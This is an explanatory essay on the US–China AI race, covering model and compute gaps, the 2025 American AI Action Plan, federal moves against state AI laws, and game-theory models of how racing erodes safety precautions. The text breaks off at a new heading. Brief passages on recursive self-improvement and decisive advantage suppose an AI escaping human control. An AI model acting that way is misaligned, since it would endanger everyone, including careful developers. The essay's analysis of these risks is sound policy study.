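# The US–China AI Race and Whether Deploying Faster Helps to Win It

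## What racing, deploying and winning mean

The US–China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence and gain the most from using it. In July 2025 President Donald Trump declared that America had started the race and was going to win it. American officials and AI companies often conclude from the race that the United States has no time for caution in building or using AI. Critics reply that hurrying can weaken the leading country, for instance by letting its rival copy its work or by causing accidents that turn the public against AI.

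The two camps often argue about different things, because "race" covers several activities and "winning" covers several outcomes. The news site Axios, in *AI's global race in the dark*, described a contest with no clear prize or finish line. Nobody has set a goal for AI that is as easy to check as putting a man on the moon.

### Four activities

*Development* means building and training more capable models, whether or not anyone outside the company uses them. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Release* means making a model available to users outside the company that built it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through an economy until most firms and agencies use it productively, which can take far longer than inventing it. Armed forces also have to field AI, which means buying it, connecting it to their own systems and trusting it enough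 to act on its output. *Deployment* commonly means putting AI into real use, which covers release to the public, adoption in the economy and military use, but not development.

A country can be quick at one of these and slow at another. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and opened it to users on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For almost four months, the United States had a model that it had developed but not released.

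Chinese companies trail American companies in development, but they are much more willing to release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights 11 days later. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model. American companies keep most of their top models on their own servers and charge customers for access.

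Robotics shows a gap between development and diffusion. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) credited Google DeepMind and the American company Physical Intelligence with the best models for controlling robots, but thought American firms might struggle to produce robots on China's scale. Unitree, just one Chinese manufacturer, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. This figure shows how ready China is for diffusion, but not how far diffusion has gone, because it doesn't measure how many of the robots are doing useful work.

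Military use can also lag behind what models are able to do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in 2026 that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and help plan operations. But China had not yet fielded them widely because they used too much energy and responded too slowly, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

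### Five meanings of winning

For many people in Silicon Valley, winning means having the strongest model before anyone else. This view rests on the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length a letter in which the writer Dan Wang describes two routes to such an advantage. An AI far more able than people might find ways to cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or it might improve itself so fast that the country controlling it gained a scientific lead no one could close. The race has a finish line only on this view, and Wang doubts that there is one because Chinese labs would probably follow close behind.

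Wang prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which has no end point. The winner would be the country that makes the widest productive use of AI, which requires electric power, factories and workers who can use the technology, as well as good models. Chan attributes a similar aim to Chinese policymakers. In Chan's account, they want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care and government, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

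Companies tend to describe winning in terms of foreign markets. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, said in March 2025 that the winner would build "the AI rails for the world", implying that businesses everywhere would come to run on the winner's technology. China does well on some versions of this measure. CNAS found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open models. But American companies earn far more from their models, so which country leads in foreign markets may depend on whether one counts downloads or revenue.

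Defence planners take winning to mean military superiority. In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, the consultancy American Global Strategies treats AI as part of the industrial base that supports both economic and military power. If that is right, a country could gain a military edge through its factories and laboratories as well as through AI weapons.

The fifth meaning of winning, and the hardest to measure, is ending up with a society that is stronger because its people are better off and its institutions still work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI so that authoritarian governments do not shape the rules for it. In this argument, leading is a means to a stronger society, which the other four kinds of win do not guarantee. A country could build the best model, sell it everywhere and arm its forces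 with it, and still end up with more fraud and little public trust.

Some of these wins conflict. *Export controls*, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, slow the development of Chinese models. American firms have also lost customers because of them. According to Chan, the American chip designer Nvidia held 90% or more of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. In 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of that market. Chan thinks the controls pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

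The useful question is when speed in one activity makes a particular kind of win more or less likely. There is no reason to expect the same answer for all twenty combinations of the four activities and five kinds of win. For example, releasing a model quickly may win foreign customers but also give a rival more material for *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

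### The models in December 2026

American companies have the most capable AI models. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. China's strongest model at the end of July was probably Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Moonshot has many domestic competitors, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs.

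The *lead* is how far one side is ahead, usually given as the number of months the other side needs to match the leader's best model. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models trailed US models by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was four months at its narrowest and 14 at its widest.

Counting the months between the two sides is difficult because labs release models weeks or months apart, so progress comes in steps, and two models seldom have exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three methods. One can compare the follower's release date with that of the nearest frontier model scoring above it, or with that of the nearest one below it, or, as the blogger prefers, draw smooth lines through both sides' scores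 and measure the distance between the lines.

The size of the American lead also depends partly on whether one measures development or release. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, between the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0) and OpenAI's o3 (146.8). That was about eight months after the Gemini version and seven and a half months after o3's release. It was more than 11 months after OpenAI announced o3, though OpenAI may have improved the model before releasing it.

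Estimates of the US–China AI gap in 2026 vary, partly because they measure different things. CNAS put China's lag at three to 12 months. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap in performance instead of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. In October the state-run newspaper China Daily put the figure at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

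Percentages like these can understate the leader's advantage. On many tests, once the leader nears full marks, others can catch up in score without catching up in ability. An average also hides differences between skills. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

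By late November some observers expected the gap to grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A reasonable estimate of the American lead is roughly four to nine months, with a wider gap in hacking. This estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, so if an American company keeps a stronger model to itself, the country's lead in development is longer.

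### Chips and the gap in computing capacity

The lead in models depends largely on chips. To train a model, a company runs it on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. This takes many thousands of chips. Companies need more chips to run the finished model for customers and to do experiments that help researchers build the next one. The industry calls the chips' processing capacity *compute* and often measures it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

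Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment on satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's chip sales which chips were probably inside. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times the estimated capacity of Horinger, and about eight times the top of the range.

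Horinger is growing, but slowly by the standards of the field. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Comparing two sites doesn't show how much compute each country has, because China could spread its chips over more places. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from 2 December 2026, compares all the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including capacity they rent abroad. In its scenarios, the American total for 2027 is between six and 12 times larger, depending mostly on how strictly Washington enforces its controls. China would be further behind if it relied on its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce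 roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 times in 2026, narrowing to 11 times in 2028.

China is only months behind in models despite a large gap in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes part of this to export controls affecting a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough for one strong model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and customers. Total compute is also a loose guide to what the leading labs use, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Chan adds that Chinese labs get more out of each chip, for instance by designing models that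 use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation probably help too.

The shortage does more damage to other kinds of winning. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips around the world because demand inside China exceeded what it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China can still gain users abroad by releasing models with open weights, because a developer in Japan or Kenya can download one and run it on any available chips, including American ones. Moonshot cannot take back the Kimi K3 weights that people have already downloaded, and those people now have a model only months behind the best that American companies sell.

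## The case for speed in the American AI Action Plan of 2025

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest official argument for speed. Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and national security adviser Marco Rubio signed it. They wrote that America must win this race as it won the space race, because the country with the biggest AI ecosystem (chips, data centres, models and the businesses that use them) will set the world's technical standards and grow richer and militarily stronger. They therefore wanted to speed up AI's development, release, spread through the economy and use in the armed forces, all at the same time. They said little about whether speeding up one of these could cause problems for another.

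### What the plan removes, funds and exports

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required basic safety reports from developers. The plan goes further by having the Office of Management and Budget work with every federal agency to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would review the investigations it opened under Biden and try to undo past settlements that burden AI companies. Agencies that fund AI would consider each state's AI rules and could give less to strict states, though the White House promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Data centres would get faster permits, sites on federal land and exemptions from environmental review.

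The plan is a list of recommendations and contains no budget. It recommends investing in automated laboratories, scientific datasets, robot and drone manufacturing, retraining for workers and secure data centres for the armed forces. It also recommends research into why models behave as they do. The White House concedes that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood", which makes the models hard to use where lives are at stake. Government testers would work with AI companies to check whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The plan proposes few new duties, but one would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy made-to-order DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. The White House therefore included some precautions, but favoured research and voluntary testing over binding rules on AI companies.

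The White House wants to export American AI technology to friendly countries and keep it from rivals. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to assemble export packages of chips, models, applications and technical standards for any country willing to join an American "AI alliance". The plan warns that if America fails to meet foreign demand, those countries will turn to its rivals. Washington would also use location features on advanced chips to check that none had reached hostile countries, restrict the sale of parts for chip-making machines, and threaten tariffs against allies that sold China what America would not. The government's *AI Action Plan* website lists three executive orders that Trump signed on 23 July 2025 to begin this work. They dealt with AI exports, permits for data centres, and what the administration calls "woke AI" in government.

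### How the race story reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the AI race back to 2017, when China's State Council issued a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used these fears to argue against limits on their work. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

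In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warned that the United States was not ready for Chinese competition. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and many of its members came from the industry. It called for more federal research money, a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips in October 2022. Some of its officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently.

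Companies have used the race to argue for different policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models before release, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, in support of requests that include new data centres and looser copyright rules.

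This history doesn't refute the case for speed, because a company can profit from a true argument. The critics have backers too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, works on catastrophic risks and has paid for much of the research on AI policy in Washington. But if people can cite the same race to justify both selling chips and withholding them, agreeing that there is a race settles very little about what to do.

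### Federal action against state AI laws

After releasing the plan, the administration used the race argument against state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". The order says that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win, and that 50 different sets of state rules make this impossible. It created a Justice Department team solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and states' own use of AI.

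Congress has not passed such a law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts of the past year as the order, a White House outline for legislation in March and a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. The pressure may still have worked in Colorado, which replaced its AI Act of 2024 in May, before any judge had ruled on a court challenge by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

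Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a compromise in June between Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Her proposal has better prospects from January 2027, when Democrats take over the House.

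Federal policy has also become a little more cautious about the models themselves. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under a voluntary scheme, companies would give the government early access to their most capable models, and the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence. According to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026), the government would have up to 30 days to assess a model before release. Trump remained unwilling to slow development, and in September he said that he did not want to cede America's edge to China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). But his administration evidently doesn't think that every month decides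 the race, since it asks companies to wait up to a month before releasing a model.

### First movers, markets and standards

David Sacks has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The argument is that countries tend to keep the technology they adopt first, because replacing it is expensive, and that a supplier whose products are widely used can set the technical standards. On this view, America should reach foreign customers before China does.

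The difficulty of switching varies widely across the AI stack. Switching models is easy, since a business can often send the same request to a different one. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, notes that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay by two law professors for the website Lawfare, add that AI has few of the network effects that make a product more valuable to each user as others join. Their best example of a first mover that lost its lead is Google, which invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used the design to overtake Google.

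A government that has filled its data centres with one company's chips and trained engineers to use them cannot easily change supplier. This is the best reply to Arbel and Tokson, who accept that there are strong arguments on both sides about lasting advantages, and it explains why the plan bundles chips with models. But the argument is then about supply, finance and price. According to Graylin, the Chinese models released around Lunar New Year 2026 were within a few per cent of the best American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. An American company would not close that price gap by releasing its next model a month earlier.

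### Gains that compound

Early gains from AI might also compound. If AI makes companies more productive, they can spend the extra income on better AI, and the government can spend the extra tax revenue on the armed forces. In that case, a small advantage today becomes a large one later, and delaying does more harm than it first appears to.

Suppose AI adds two percentage points to annual growth in both countries, but starts doing so a year earlier in the United States. The American economy would end up about 2% larger relative to China's than it would otherwise have been, and that advantage would stay at 2% for as long as AI added equally to growth in both countries. It would widen only if AI kept adding more to American growth, for example because American profits paid for AI that China could not copy.

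A lead in one field may also not carry over to another. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, expects an "asymmetric" division between the two powers. He thinks American companies, with their advantage in compute, could keep the lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines and factories. Kahl thought Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers made that outcome more likely. The sales were slow to start, partly because Beijing made its own companies seek permission to buy. In an earlier essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security agencies and another to spread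 it through the economy while managing the disruption.

The plan itself supports part of this criticism. The White House says the bottleneck is now slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, rather than a shortage of models or tools. If so, compounding gains will come mainly from hospitals, factories and offices learning to use existing models.

### Learning by releasing

Laboratory tests cannot show everything that will happen when millions of people use a model, and a company can fix only the faults it knows about, so releasing early should lead to a better product, and perhaps a safer one. The White House comes closest to this argument when it calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry, though it offers no evidence of how much companies learn this way.

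The Action Plan's proposal is more careful than a general call for speed. It proposes that regulators set up sandboxes, where companies can deploy and test AI quickly as long as they share their data and results. A sandbox is useful because somebody records what goes wrong and tells others. People could learn more from a trial in a few hundred hospitals than from a launch to the whole public that nobody studies. The argument for speed is therefore good for early trials but much weaker for releasing everything to everyone.

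Rivals also learn from a release. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before it answers. The company kept quiet about its methods, but as Arbel and Tokson point out, rivals learned the most important thing from the release, which was that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model of the same kind. Researchers had suspected for years that longer reasoning would help. DeepSeek might therefore have developed such a model without OpenAI's example, but after o1 it no longer had to gamble on an unproven idea.

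### Rules and the side that obeys them

When R1 appeared, Sacks said that Biden's executive order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The argument is that following rules slows companies down, and Chinese companies don't follow American rules, so each new American rule gives China time.

China does regulate AI, however. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American technology companies in China, calls its AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and says that the government reviews models before their public release. But Graylin gives no figure for how much the rules delay Chinese companies, so this doesn't show that they slow companies as much as American rules do.

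Defenders of speed have a better case on treaties than on domestic law. NIPP, a national security think tank in Virginia, argues that Beijing complies with agreements selectively, gaining access to foreign markets, where courts enforce treaties, while protecting its own. If China treated an AI agreement the same way, the United States would lose time to China by complying. That risk is a reason to insist on verification, but it has no bearing on whether Colorado should require companies to test their models.

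The complaint about 50 sets of state rules is reasonable, particularly for small companies without many lawyers. But it would be just as reasonable if China had no AI industry, and a strict federal law would solve the problem as well as a weak one. Some rules may even speed up adoption. The White House lists distrust of AI and a lack of clear standards for managing its risks among the causes of slow adoption. If a hospital is waiting for guidance on how to test an AI system, removing the testing requirement will not make it adopt the system faster.

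### Why democracies should lead

Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." His warning is a harsher version of Anthropic's argument for democratic leadership in AI. Both depend on the assumptions that such leadership brings power over other countries and that democracies would use that power better than the Chinese Communist Party would.

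Many critics of the race would accept both assumptions. The assumptions imply that democracies should stay ahead, but not how fast they need to go. A country with a year's lead can accept delays that would be dangerous for a country with a week's. Racing could also damage the democracy it is supposed to protect if it left a few officials and company executives in control of very powerful AI.

Critics also question whether China is racing to build AGI. Its main programme for AI doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop it. NIPP would reply that the rivalry doesn't depend on AGI. In its view, the two governments want different world orders, and AI is a means of getting them. China's aims could also change quickly if its leaders came to believe that AGI was close, so its present plans are weak evidence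 of what it will do later.

### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

All these arguments would matter less if the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI could dominate the others for good. A few months might then settle everything. Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, found four separate claims inside this idea:

- It is possible to build an AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
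- It would be good if the United States were the first to have one.
- The United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort.
- Racing to build it is the best course even after China has reacted.

A country can win a race and still be worse off than if nobody had raced, yet people who favour racing usually defend only the last claim and assume the others are true.

The usual explanation of how a lead of months could be enough is *recursive self-improvement*. AI systems take over AI research and build a better system, which does the research faster and builds a better one still. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and this process then makes progress five times as fast. Six months later, American labs have made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace, while Chinese labs are only reaching the point where the speed-up begins. The lead is still six months in time,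 but it is five times as large in ability. It stays that large until American progress slows down, and then China closes the gap.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would accelerate so much. Most technologies meet diminishing returns, and so does training models with more compute, where each further gain requires more compute than the last. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to set the final limit. Their point about compute is weaker than it looks, because it applies to companies using more chips with the same methods, whereas an AI doing research would be looking for better methods. Kahl noted in January 2026 that leading American models could already write and debug code on their own, so AI does some of the work of building its successors. It is uncertain how much this speeds up research as a whole, since new ideas still have to be tested on scarce chips. If chips are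 the limit, the United States has the advantage, at least for now.

China has so far been a fast follower, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that a monopoly is hard to keep, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did. Some leads last much longer. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories and in skills that are hard to write down. AI partly resembles both cases, because the ideas spread easily but the chips do not. A model that never leaves the company is also harder to copy, because outsiders cannot distil it, although spies might still steal it. Anyone who believes that a short lead could be decisive therefore has reason to develop AI quickly without releasing it.

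The United States would still have to turn a lead in AI into power over China. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to impose its will on much weaker opponents. Those wars show how hard it is to govern another country, but an American government with a large enough lead might settle for disabling China's weapons. That would also be difficult because, according to Arbel and Tokson, many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which protects them from hacking. An American president also might not use the advantage. In the 1950s the United States had good reason to fear that the Soviet Union would catch up in nuclear weapons, but it did not attack. Using a lead in this way also assumes that the leading country can control the AI it has built.

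Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute uses the history of the atomic bomb to consider when being first in AI would matter. He argues that the Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States, but that it is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference during the Cold War. He thinks the importance of being first in AI depends on whether AI will be a greater weapon than the bomb, and on whether America and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage.

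The more decisive an American lead would be, the less likely China is to let America gain it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* says that if Chinese planners thought America was about to build an AI far beyond human ability, they could either accept permanent subordination or try to stop the project with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race makes this danger worse by creating a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind.

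Defenders of speed can answer that a temporary lead can still be worth having. In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would use such a lead to bargain. It would have the stronger armed forces, and it would offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Mateusz objects that China would probably catch up before the coalition had achieved much, and that advocates of racing seldom explain what America should do with its lead in the meantime. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, as it would be in any important industry, but that the government should weigh its benefits against the risks of hurrying, as it does with medicines and cars.

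Amodei's plan also relies on more than speed. The democracies would scale up quickly, secure their own supply of chips, and keep advanced chips from their rivals. If restricting China's access to chips delayed it by three months, American companies could spend three months testing their models without losing any of their lead.

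## Game-theory models of a race between rivals

A leading country can slow down a little and still finish first, but how much depends on how its rival would respond. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, gives a way to work this out. Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

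### How much safety a leader can afford

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

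A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the second-best team is behind the leader by Δ. Once the leader has chosen *s*, the follower has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Or it can undercut the leader by taking fewer precautions. To make up the gap it must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its AI then works with about that probability. Undercutting therefore pays only if

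*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Some values of *s*, which is also the chance that the winner's AI works safely, are:

| Lead (Δ) | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
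| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

At full enmity, the follower would take any risk to avoid losing, so the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.2 therefore gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5, because the follower would rather lose to a fairly safe AI than win with a more dangerous one. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. If the two teams are level, disaster is certain, even if they barely mind losing to each other.

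This supports part of the case for speed, since a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But Δ is a gap in capability, so better research or more chips would increase it, while taking fewer precautions would not. The model also includes no benefit from releasing AI to the public or getting businesses to use it. If an early release helped the follower catch up, Δ would shrink and the leader would have to take more risks.

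The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead describes a race in which the risk falls only on the team that ignores safety. Safe teams pay an extra cost and take one step per round, while unsafe teams move faster. An unsafe team moving one and a half times as fast would finish a 30-step project in 20 rounds. Some AI accidents fit this description, such as a faulty product that ruins the company selling it, but an AI that escaped human control would also endanger teams that had been careful.

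### More teams and more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a random capability between 0 and µ. A large µ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. They compared three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; and everybody knows everything. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

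| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. But it can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats several rivals. At µ = 10 and full enmity, for example, the risk falls from about 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

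There may be many real competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though most of the programmes had no chance of leading. At the frontier today, the best models from American companies are probably closer to each other than to China's. If so, competition among those companies may put more pressure on safety than competition with China does, unless enmity towards China is much greater than enmity between the companies.

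Surprisingly, the risk in the model is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks if they are weak, and teams that know everyone's take large risks if the race is close. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero when no team knows any capability, 33% when each team knows only its own and 42% when each knows both. At lower enmity and lower µ, the risk can be lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, as the third row of the table shows.

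### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two competing states the same choice between safety and performance, but lets the weaker performer win sometimes. The parameter *m* measures the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small advantage brings victory. If one state's performance is 0.2 higher, its chance of winning is 55% at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 5 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/*e*, so the older model is a special case of this one.

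More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then adds more to a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness (*m*) is low, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities, because those far behind see no point in gambling. This knowledge can be more dangerous when *m* is high, because states that find themselves close together abandon safety to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, the effect of this knowledge switched from safer to more dangerous at *m* = 6.

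The best historical illustration of these models is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build up its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information would probably have calmed that race, but the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect on the race to launch satellites. Washington saw that a race it had treated as unimportant was close, and President Eisenhower gave new urgency to a delayed satellite programme.

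Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't test it. Nobody has measured *m* for any real race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some more direct evidence. In that experiment, players who fell behind developed their AI less safely.

A laggard's behaviour may also depend on how hostile it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile states but raises it between very hostile ones. That contradicts the rule that a longer lead is safer. A Chinese government that thought it was losing a struggle for survival might gamble more as it fell further behind.

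Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A democracy facing an autocracy that minds less will take fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. This formalizes the complaint that American rules only hold back the side that obeys them. Skipping precautions to go faster may make sense for the democracy, but it raises the risk for everyone, including itself.

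### Rivals who can respond to each other

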